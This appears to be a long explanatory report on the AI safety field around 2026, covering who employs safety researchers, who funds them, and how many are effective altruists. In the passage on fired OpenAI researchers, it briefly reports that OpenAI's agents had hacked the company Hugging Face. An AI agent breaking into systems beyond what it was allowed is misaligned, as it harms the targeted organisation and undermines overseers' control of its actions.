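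OpenAI denied disbanding its AI risk team and told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that its research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) treats the matter as disputed. In both accounts, OpenAI still employs specialists on these dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team.

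Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives the case for and against this kind of reorganisation. A separate safety team may see a model only after its developers have made most of the important decisions, while safety researchers who work alongside the developers can find problems earlier. But a separate team can oppose a release without answering to the people who want to ship it. The reorganisation also makes safety researchers harder to count, because one who moves to a general research team may get a job title that Glass.ai would not recognise. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether that person still works on safety.

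In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "significant breach of trust". Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believed he was really fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

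OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns, and the published accounts don't contain enough detail to show who is right. The dispute shows one drawback of moving safety research into companies. An outside evaluator like METR depends on employees for information about a company's models, and the company decides what those employees may discuss.

Anthropic has lost prominent staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, warning in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counts at least four senior departures from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in about a week, though the reasons varied. Such reports are useful evidence of discontent, but they are a poor guide to the size of safety teams because resignations get more attention than new hires.

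### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs across McAleese's two tables, more than any other employer. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its researchers test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. METR does similar work, but the institute is part of a government, which can act on the results. It still depends on AI companies to give it early access to their models, which British law does not require.

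The American institute is much smaller, with ten FTEs by McAleese's count. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, so its name, too, no longer includes "safety". The European AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

Jobs at these institutes are open to people who have had no contact with effective altruism, but the jobs depend on politics. A new minister can change an institute's purpose or cut its staff, much as the head of a company can.

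### Universities and the older institutes

University groups are small, averaging about eight FTEs in McAleese's table. They tend to form around one professor, so they can disappear when that person moves. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024, according to McAleese, and Bowman now works at Anthropic. Other groups include David Bau's, which works on interpretability and has 12 FTEs, and Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, which has 10. Yang's is the only group identified as Chinese in the technical table. The researcher from CHAI thought that many other Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety.

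McAleese's table also marks the two oldest organisations on the list as closed in 2024. Oxford University closed one of them, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, that April. According to the institute, the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or fundraising in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside the institute in 2018 and later became independent. McAleese lists it with 40 FTEs, four times as many as the institute.

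The other is Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It still exists, but it has shifted from technical research to warning the public and governments about advanced AI. McAleese excludes MIRI's ten technical FTEs from the active total and lists five non-technical FTEs under advocacy.

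## Who pays for AI safety work

Frontier companies pay their own safety researchers, while most independent safety organisations rely on grants. Funders linked to effective altruism provided about 96 per cent of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025. Their share of total spending, including government money and company salaries, could be anywhere from about 28 to 70 per cent, because outsiders can only guess what the companies spend.

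### How the money reaches researchers

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, finds most of the organisations it supports through its own research. Its staff investigate an organisation and recommend a grant. The money usually comes from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation then hires researchers or passes the money on, as Kairos does for student safety groups. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese found that the funder's median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and its average $1.67 million, so a few very large grants make up much of the total.

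The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Part-time recommenders assess the applicants in each round. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives much smaller grants, with a median of $25,000. Many go to individuals who want to change career or do independent research. In 2022 about 40 per cent of the LTFF's funding came from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, so Moskovitz and Tuna indirectly funded some LTFF grantees. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that the LTFF and Open Philanthropy later aimed to become more independent of each other.

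The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, describes several other philanthropic funders. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, supports work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics, including some who work on AI safety.

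Governments pay the staff of their own institutes and also give research grants. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $10 million on AI safety in each of 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as reverse-engineering models to find unexpected behaviour. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, supplied $5 million of the $20 million total.

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Britain also funds outside research through the institute's Alignment Project and through ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research. In 2022 UK Research and Innovation, which funds British universities, announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students. Responsible and trustworthy AI was one of the programme's priorities, alongside health, farming and defence, so at most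 part of that money counts as safety funding.

AI companies pay their safety staff from revenue and investors' money, and have also made some outside grants. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for technical safety research, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced another $10 million, mainly for better ways of testing models.

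### Amounts from 2022 to 2026

The amounts below are in millions of dollars and cover AI safety only, except where marked. A dash means that the figure is missing.

| Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | – | 46 | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | 32 | closed | closed | closed | closed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | – | 30 | 13 | 29 | 20–40 (all causes) |
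| Long-Term Future Fund | – | 4 | 4 | 3 | – |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | under 30 | over 60 | 350 |
| Macroscopic | – | – | – | 30 | 100 |
| Manifund | – | – | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | – | 10 | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | – | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | – | 0 | 250 |
| US National Science Foundation | – | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| British government | – | £100m announced, years unspecified | – | – | – |
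| Company salaries and computing | – | – | – | – | – |

Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 onwards come from its own *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. McAleese worked out most of the earlier amounts from funders' grant databases. Most of the other figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the bulletin, whose compiler often had to guess. For example, Longview's $350 million is roughly double what it moved in the first half of 2026. The figure for the Long-Term Future Fund is especially uncertain, because the fund hasn't posted a payout report since early 2024. EA Funds, which runs it, has since announced a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

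*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorted 89 organisations funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund into causes after a brief look at their websites. It put about 86 per cent of the $34 million in funding, or $29 million, under AI.

McAleese's estimate that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, spent $46 million on AI safety in 2023 isn't comparable with the funder's own later figures. McAleese added up grants in the public database, a method that gave $63.6 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving's own total for that year was $168 million, which includes security work and field-building. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, warned that the database generally leaves out money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna (*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, 2025). Technical research alone received $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*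 (2026).

The billion dollars for 2026 is a total of commitments, and researchers will spend some of it in later years. It includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Spreading grants over several years probably explains how Coefficient Giving can commit over $1 billion to AI while being on track to give away only $2 billion altogether, about half of it to global health charities. Zachary Robinson said in an AFP report published by Khaleej Times that global health gets much more money than AI. That may no longer be true of Coefficient Giving, especially as The Next Web reports that the funder described its 2026 increase for global health as a one-off.

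### The loss of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 and shut in November, when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that it gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August. He left out later grants because recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August. Other grantees had hired staff or made plans counting on promised money that never arrived.

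Open Philanthropy set up a programme for grantees who had lost money and helped some of them. But it also paused most new commitments in its longtermist portfolio, which included AI safety. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, gave several reasons for a stricter standard, including that more projects wanted the same money and that Meta shares, a large part of Moskovitz's fortune, had fallen in value. Open Philanthropy ended the pause in January 2023 but kept the stricter standard.

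The effect on planning was much larger than $32 million. Berger (2024) writes in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and that the fund's collapse cut the expected money for reducing global catastrophic risks by more than half. Open Philanthropy assumes by default that the benefit of funding a field grows with the logarithm of the total, *F*. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to 1/*F*, so halving *F* doubles it. By this reasoning, the collapse gave Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more on AI safety, even while it was turning down projects it would have funded a year earlier.

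Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving's grants for catastrophic risks had barely grown in 2023 because it was hiring the staff to make them. Four new funders, including Manifund and Lightspeed Grants, together committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, but this covered other causes too, and some of it may have come from existing donors. So for about a year, nobody fully replaced the Future Fund. Coefficient Giving has since made up for the lost funding many times over, which has left the field more dependent on one funder than it was in the summer of 2022.

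### The effective altruist share

Any estimate of effective altruism's share of the funding depends first on which funders count as part of the movement. Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, Longview, Macroscopic and Manifund are fairly easy to include, because their founders, staff or donors have close ties to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a less clear case, since Tallinn was paying for work on AI risk before effective altruism took it up, but the estimates here include it.

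Those six provided $479 million, or 96 per cent, of the about $499 million that the philanthropic funders in the table spent in 2025. Leaving out Tallinn's fund would lower the share to 90 per cent. This is the best available estimate for independent non-profits, but it is rough because some of the money went to universities, some was probably counted twice when one funder gave to another, and the table leaves out small donors.

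Figures for yearly government spending are mostly missing, so including governments requires an assumption. McAleese's staff counts include 136 full-time equivalents at government bodies. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $41 million. A round figure of $100 million also allows for computing and research grants.

McAleese estimated company spending by multiplying the number of safety staff by their average salary, then doubling the result to cover benefits, offices and computing. He got $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He thought this was probably too low, because companies spend so much on computing. Pay has become a bigger factor since then. Berger wrote in March 2026 that some people he wanted to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company.

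The estimates below use the two staff counts for the companies, McAleese's 90 researchers and Glass.ai's broader count of 373. They assume each person costs twice their salary, or $1 million for a salary of $500,000 and $3 million for a salary of $1.5 million.

| What counts as AI safety funding in 2025 | Total | EA-linked funders | Coefficient Giving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy only | $499m | 96% | 70% |
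| Philanthropy, governments, and 90 company staff at $1m each | $689m | 70% | 51% |
| Philanthropy, governments, and 373 company staff at $1m each | $972m | 49% | 36% |
| Philanthropy, governments, and 373 company staff at $3m each | $1,718m | 28% | 20% |

Doubling the assumed government spending would lower the 70 per cent to about 61 per cent, so the company figures matter more than the government ones. Company spending may be higher than even the last row shows, because large experiments on frontier models can cost far more than the salaries of the people running them.

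None of these totals includes ordinary university research. McAleese discusses a rough estimate that academics contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruists do, even after heavily discounting loosely related work. Adding an equal amount for academia would cut the movement's share from 96 per cent to about half. If AI safety is defined broadly enough to include fairness and medical uses, that share would be much smaller still.

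The plans for 2026 would lower the philanthropic share from 96 to about 85 per cent, almost entirely because of one new funder, the OpenAI Foundation. This non-profit, which has a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away at least $1 billion this year across all its causes, and the bulletin's compiler guesses that $250 million of it will go to AI safety. The compiler was struck that the other big funders had all been in the field for years and that AI's new fame had brought in few new donors.

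### Dependence on one funder

Coefficient Giving provided about 70 per cent of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, so its internal problems affect the whole field. Berger later judged that the roughly $50 million Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety research in 2024 was too little. The organisation had struggled to hire a senior specialist, and disappointing results from earlier grants had made it slow to notice that better models were making the research more productive. In 2025 it invited proposals on a list of research directions and more than tripled its technical spending, to $157 million. Many of the researchers it funded in 2025 could presumably have used the money a year earlier.

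Coefficient Giving's staff also increasingly decide which organisations should exist. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes how they look for a gap in the field, outline a project to fill it and then headhunt a founder. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. Its largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million, more than five times what Tallinn's fund gave to AI in 2025. It went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

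Decisions have become quicker too. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after his first conversation with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Speed is valuable to anyone who thinks transformative AI may be a few years away, but it also lets two or three people with a mistaken view direct a lot of money before anyone objects. One reader of Muehlhauser's post cited the 2017 grant to OpenAI as a warning, saying it looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and that the funder should publicly discuss what went wrong.

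Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving said it was short of grantmakers when five good organisations could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to diversify their funders and find money from other sources scarcer, while others are waiting for his staff to have time to assess them. He said that still others could use more money productively, but not enough so to meet the funder's standard. Organisations in this last group have few other places to ask for that much money.

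Berger's main defence is that his grantees disagree profoundly about how likely catastrophic risks are and what to do about them. He cites, for example, one paper which found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and another, from RAND, which reported that current models did not increase the risk. He would like more funders to join the field. His staff also advise other donors, who provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025. In his 2026 letter he also warns against becoming a "strategic funder" that treats grantees almost like subcontractors.

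His example is good evidence that grantees can publish conflicting results. It is weaker evidence about research agendas, because people who disagree about the size of a risk may still choose subjects that the same funder likes. But the cases above don't show that researchers changed their subjects to please Coefficient Giving either. To establish that, someone would have to compare the proposals the funder accepted with those it rejected, or researchers' work before and after a grant.

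Funders have different priorities. Tallinn favours efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, off-switches and liability laws, while Schmidt Sciences puts more of its wider AI money into beneficial uses and faster progress. Even a small second funder can therefore sustain work that the largest one doesn't want.

Coefficient Giving depends on the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna, who decide whether to make the grants it recommends. Berger wrote in 2024 that the couple had become more involved, so some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views. The assets available to Coefficient Giving fell by about half during 2022, then recovered half of the loss, partly because of changes in Meta's share price.

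### Money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's co-founders may become a much larger source of money. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. *Forbes* then estimated their wealth at about $3.7 billion each, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion, or roughly forty times all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2025. That estimate valued the company at $183 billion, when it was already discussing a valuation of $350 billion.

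No one knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Dario Amodei wrote about the pledge in an essay warning that extreme concentrations of wealth could "break society", so he may also have poverty and inequality in mind. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where the money goes, because many employees have almost certainly taken the movement's 10 per cent pledge. That influence is likely, but people who took the 10 per cent pledge often give to global health.

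*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that new philanthropic assets, mainly from Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings, could reach $370 billion. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the total would be about $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation gives. The estimate covers giving to every cause, not only AI safety, and depends on both listings going well. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Even so, Coefficient Giving is spending faster, partly to prepare, because it believes organisations need time to grow before they can use larger sums well.

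Money from AI shares has two drawbacks as a source of safety funding. The Next Web points out that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them became stronger. The funding also creates a conflict of interest, because organisations that investigate AI companies, such as Redwood Research and METR, would rely on donors whose wealth depends on one of those companies doing well. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of its money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

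Hundreds of new donors could make safety organisations less dependent on that couple, though perhaps not on the couple's advisers. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and assess projects for them. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of these donors, so an organisation it considers weak could approach many more funders and still be turned down.

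## How many safety researchers are effective altruists

Nobody knows how many AI safety researchers are effective altruists, because no one has taken a census. The movement has no membership list, and staff pages and conference papers don't record what people believe. The evidence comes from surveys, studies of how the community works, and co-authorship networks.

Any percentage would also depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 people whose papers at twelve conferences since 2020 matched keywords for safety and none for AI ethics. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these were 600 people, all effective altruists, and that nobody else in the field was. Effective altruists would then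 make up 100 per cent of McAleese's count but only 6 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's. If all 600 were among the 1,233 people in Roytburg and Miller's count with at least two papers, they would make up 49 per cent of that smaller group.

### AE Studio's two surveys

The most relevant surveys come from AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists at the same time.

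| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | about 125 | about 250 |
| Male | 84% | 60% |
| Most common age group | under 30 | over 30 |
| Involved for two years or more | about 40% | about 65% |
| Politically progressive | about 55% | about 80% |

The surveys don't show how much the two groups overlap. The second survey was only for effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. Alignment researchers who were also effective altruists belonged in the first survey, and the published results don't include a count of them.

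The two groups differed in their values. Effective altruists scored higher on compassion (fairness and care for vulnerable people), while alignment researchers scored higher on liberty (personal freedom and resistance to government control). Both scored low on respect for tradition. Together with the political gap, this suggests that alignment researchers were not a random sample of the movement, even in 2024. Some of the difference may be because the alignment group was younger and more male. The scores are averages, so they can't show whether a particular researcher is an effective altruist.

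AE Studio found nearly all its alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong, the rationalist forum. A professor who works on robustness and never reads LessWrong had little chance of seeing the survey, so the sample probably overrepresents the older community. But the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, and 18 per cent helped to lead an alignment organisation.

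AE Studio also promised to give $40 to charity for each eligible response. One respondent heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a research programme short of money, and answered largely because of the donation. This person doubted they had done enough to be called an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 that the alignment survey raised, although only seven respondents said they were involved with the camp.

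The mix of respondents affected at least some results. About 55 per cent of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75 per cent of those who had not. AE Studio replied that its main findings held when it filtered the data by criteria like this, and that about three-quarters of the sample had done alignment work for more than a year.

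The survey provides weaker evidence about motives. More than 70 per cent of the researchers showed very little tendency to discount the future, which Berg and colleagues thought made sense for "rationalist longtermist thinkers". But the questions were about money, such as whether to take a smaller sum now or a larger one later, so someone saving for a house might answer the same way as someone who cares about people living a thousand years from now.

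### Effective altruists disagree about AI

In AE Studio's other survey, effective altruists rated global health, animal welfare and research on which causes to support as more promising than AI risk, although critics often assume that effective altruists put AI first. About a quarter of respondents agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45 per cent disagreed.

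Rethink Priorities, which runs the much larger EA Survey, disputed the conclusion that effective altruists are lukewarm about longtermism. In its own data, support for work on AI risk rises with involvement in the movement. AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities among both the more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations and the about 800 people working directly on a cause. It also objected to the word "promising", because respondents could call every cause promising or reserve the word for causes at an early stage. The EA Survey instead asks which causes should get more resources.

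AE Studio replied that its sample was also highly engaged, because it had looked for people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. But it had excluded technical alignment researchers, who are presumably the effective altruists most concerned about AI risk. That exclusion alone would lower the average rating for AI risk. The EA Survey is the better guide to the movement's priorities, because it is larger and includes those researchers. Its results suggest that the movement is divided, with AI most popular among the most engaged members.

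The EA Survey can't show how many safety researchers are effective altruists. It finds its respondents through the movement, so at best it could show what share of effective altruists work on AI. Using that to calculate the share of safety researchers who are effective altruists would require reliable totals for both groups, which don't exist.

AE Studio's surveys also give a reason to distrust insiders' impressions. AE Studio asked people for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. On a five-point scale, effective altruists gave AI risk an average of 3.84 but expected the community to give it 4.43. Most alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did. Both groups imagined their community as closer to its stereotype than the survey responses showed. An experienced researcher who says that "everyone"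 in the field is an effective altruist, or that hardly anyone is, could easily be making the same mistake.

### Concern about AI outside the movement

Worrying about catastrophe is weak evidence that a researcher is an effective altruist, because others worry about it too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But most respondents knew little about the ideas that the older safety community had developed.

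| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence: systems with different goals seeking the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: giving an AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

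The last idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and regular readers of LessWrong would almost certainly have come across it. Many of the experts who thought catastrophic risk deserved attention had therefore probably spent little time in that community. The paper's abstract makes the gap look wider by saying that only 21 per cent had "heard of" instrumental convergence. In the full results, 21 per cent knew the concept well or fairly well, and 37 per cent knew at least a little about it.

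Field suggests that some experts dismiss the risks because they don't know the research. The people who knew least about instrumental convergence were more likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The experts also read short passages about AI, including Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and barely changed their minds. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the theory that more information would win sceptics over.

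About one in ten of the 1,090 people invited took part, and those already interested in safety had more reason to, so true familiarity may be even lower than the survey found. Ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the study, so they can't represent the profession. The survey did not require respondents to say whether they were effective altruists. It is useful here because it shows that being concerned about catastrophe and belonging to the safety community are different things.

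### How the community passes on its beliefs

Someone can take on effective altruist ideas without joining the movement. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is a qualitative study of how this might happen. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. A prize, for example, can lead an outsider to spend months on a question that people in the community chose.

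On this account, safety researchers carry the community's ideas with them as they move into companies, universities and government. That would be true only if newcomers adopt the older members' beliefs instead of replacing them, and the study wasn't designed to test whether they do. It examined the places where the community is strongest, which is a sensible way to learn how the culture works but doesn't reliably show how many safety researchers share it.

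In written answers to AE Studio's survey, some alignment researchers described their field as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few leading thinkers, with no good way of correcting its own mistakes. A language model summarised these answers and Berg and colleagues picked out what struck them, so it isn't clear how many people made each complaint.

A mistaken belief that a group shares can last a long time if few people test one another's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main result, and found none. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 28 per cent (the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval), and nobody else checked how he classified the papers. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations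 properly.

Navaie traces groupthink to the habits of mainstream AI research, where peer review is light and researchers get little credit for replicating or criticizing other people's work. Safety papers have been moving to that field's conferences, so the shift from effective altruism to machine learning may not reduce groupthink. Researchers who move from LessWrong to NeurIPS will meet people with more varied opinions, but reviewers there may not check their results more carefully.

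### Mapping who works with whom

A co-authorship network lets people study a field without relying on what its members say about themselves. Each researcher is a point, and a line joins two researchers who have written a paper together. In Roytburg and Miller's network, the distance between co-authors is one divided by their number of joint papers, so people who write together more often are closer. If Ann and Ben have written four papers together, they are 0.25 apart. If Ben has written one with Chen, those two are 1 apart, and the distance from Ann to Chen through Ben is 1.25.

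Roytburg and Miller examined how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and unfair automated decisions. They searched 102,329 conference papers using one list of keywords for safety and another for ethics, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They classified authors as safety or ethics researchers if their papers matched only that field's list, and as mixed if they matched both. They dropped authors with only one paper to keep the network of authors from becoming too sparse, which left 4,564 authors.

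They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same group. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were to another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because each link between the groups lowers both groups' percentages but is counted only once in the total. For every such link, these percentages imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 out of 5.9 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a group.

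The calculation works only if every author belongs to one side or the other, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have either left them out or assigned each to a side. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields and exaggerates the split.

Their other tests still point to a real divide. They shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, kept all the links in place, and recalculated the distances. In the real network, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent in the shuffled networks. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two fields, but the figure was 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather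 than from who works on safety or ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied the same divide in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by analysing the content of papers instead of mapping their authors. They used a language model to score 3,536 AI ethics and safety papers on how much each engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two. The model classed 95.4 per cent as "disengaged". Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

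Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise would count as disengaged for not discussing racial bias, even though it had no reason to. The scoring was also difficult. When they scored 272 papers themselves, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the second pair of figures is a less independent check.

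The evidence doesn't suggest that safety researchers who don't engage with AI ethics are closer to effective altruism, even though ethics researchers have been among the movement's sharpest critics. About a fifth of the papers that didn't engage with both fields dealt with robustness, which is one of the oldest parts of safety research and among the least connected to effective altruism. None of the papers that tried to bridge the two fields or attacked the other side dealt with robustness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism.

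Neither study measures how close safety researchers are to the rest of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller discarded about 94 per cent of the papers they had collected before drawing the network. A safety researcher who had also written ten computer vision papers with colleagues would look isolated, because the network omits those papers.

Researchers could put all 102,329 discarded papers back into the network and measure how many steps separate safety authors from everyone else. They could compare the result with a subfield of similar size, since any small group looks somewhat cut off. Repeating this for each year would show whether safety was moving closer to the mainstream. It still wouldn't identify effective altruists, because they can write papers with anyone.

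### What a link proves

In the autumn of 2026, during the political attack on effective altruism, critics including DataRepublican and the Stanford Review published maps of ties to the movement. Such maps are hard to interpret because ties, identity and influence are different things. A tie is a recorded connection, such as a grant, a job or a conference talk. Identity is whether someone considers themselves an effective altruist, and influence is whether the movement changed what they think or do.

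Any of the three can occur without the others. A student who switches to AI safety after reading 80,000 Hours has been influenced by effective altruism, but may leave no record of it. A professor may have a grant from the US National Science Foundation's safety programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and so have a financial tie to the couple behind Open Philanthropy without knowing who they are. Dario Amodei took the giving pledge but rejects the label "effective altruist".

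Longer chains of connections are even weaker evidence that someone is an effective altruist. For example, Dustin Moskovitz funded Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. OpenAI employed Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, which has hired thousands of people recently. A map of these links would connect Moskovitz to any engineer Anthropic hired this year.

The links differ a good deal in strength. Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which came with the grant, is good evidence that he had an opportunity to influence the company, but not of what its employees believed. He and Amodei were once roommates, which is relevant to how the grant came about but is weak evidence that they shared beliefs. Amodei's pledge is better evidence of his own views because he chose to make it and it cost him money, although he made it sixteen years ago.

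The friendships between Anthropic's founders and effective altruists are almost no evidence that an engineer at the company is an effective altruist. At least four in five of Anthropic's staff have arrived since the end of 2024. They joined one of the best-known companies in the world, and most had obvious reasons for joining that were unrelated to those friendships.

Forum accounts and conference talks are weak evidence that a researcher is an effective altruist. LessWrong is one of the main places where people discuss alignment research, so a researcher may need an account to follow the work, and critics of effective altruism have accounts too. A researcher's posts there are much more informative than the account itself. A talk at an effective altruism conference shows that the organisers wanted to hear the speaker, who may have used the talk to disagree with them. Several ties of different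 kinds over many years, such as a job, a pledge and repeated donations, would be far stronger evidence than any single tie.

Counting the names on a map of the field can't produce a reliable percentage of safety researchers who are effective altruists, because the map includes people effective altruism never influenced and leaves out others whose careers it changed.

Asking people directly would work better, provided that the sample was random. A survey could draw names from safety papers and the staff of safety teams, then ask separately whether people consider themselves effective altruists, how they entered the field and who has paid them. With 400 replies, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Getting that many replies would take about 4,000 invitations at Field's response rate, and the people who replied might still differ from those who didn't. The survey would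 also have to be anonymous, because the government's hostility to effective altruism now gives researchers a reason to deny any connection with it.

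## Whether AI safety and effective altruism should separate

In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, Tom Barnes (2023) proposed that AI safety should grow among people who work on AI and machine learning, and that effective altruism should grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. The idea, which he called rough speculation, came to him while filling in a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who help run the movement.

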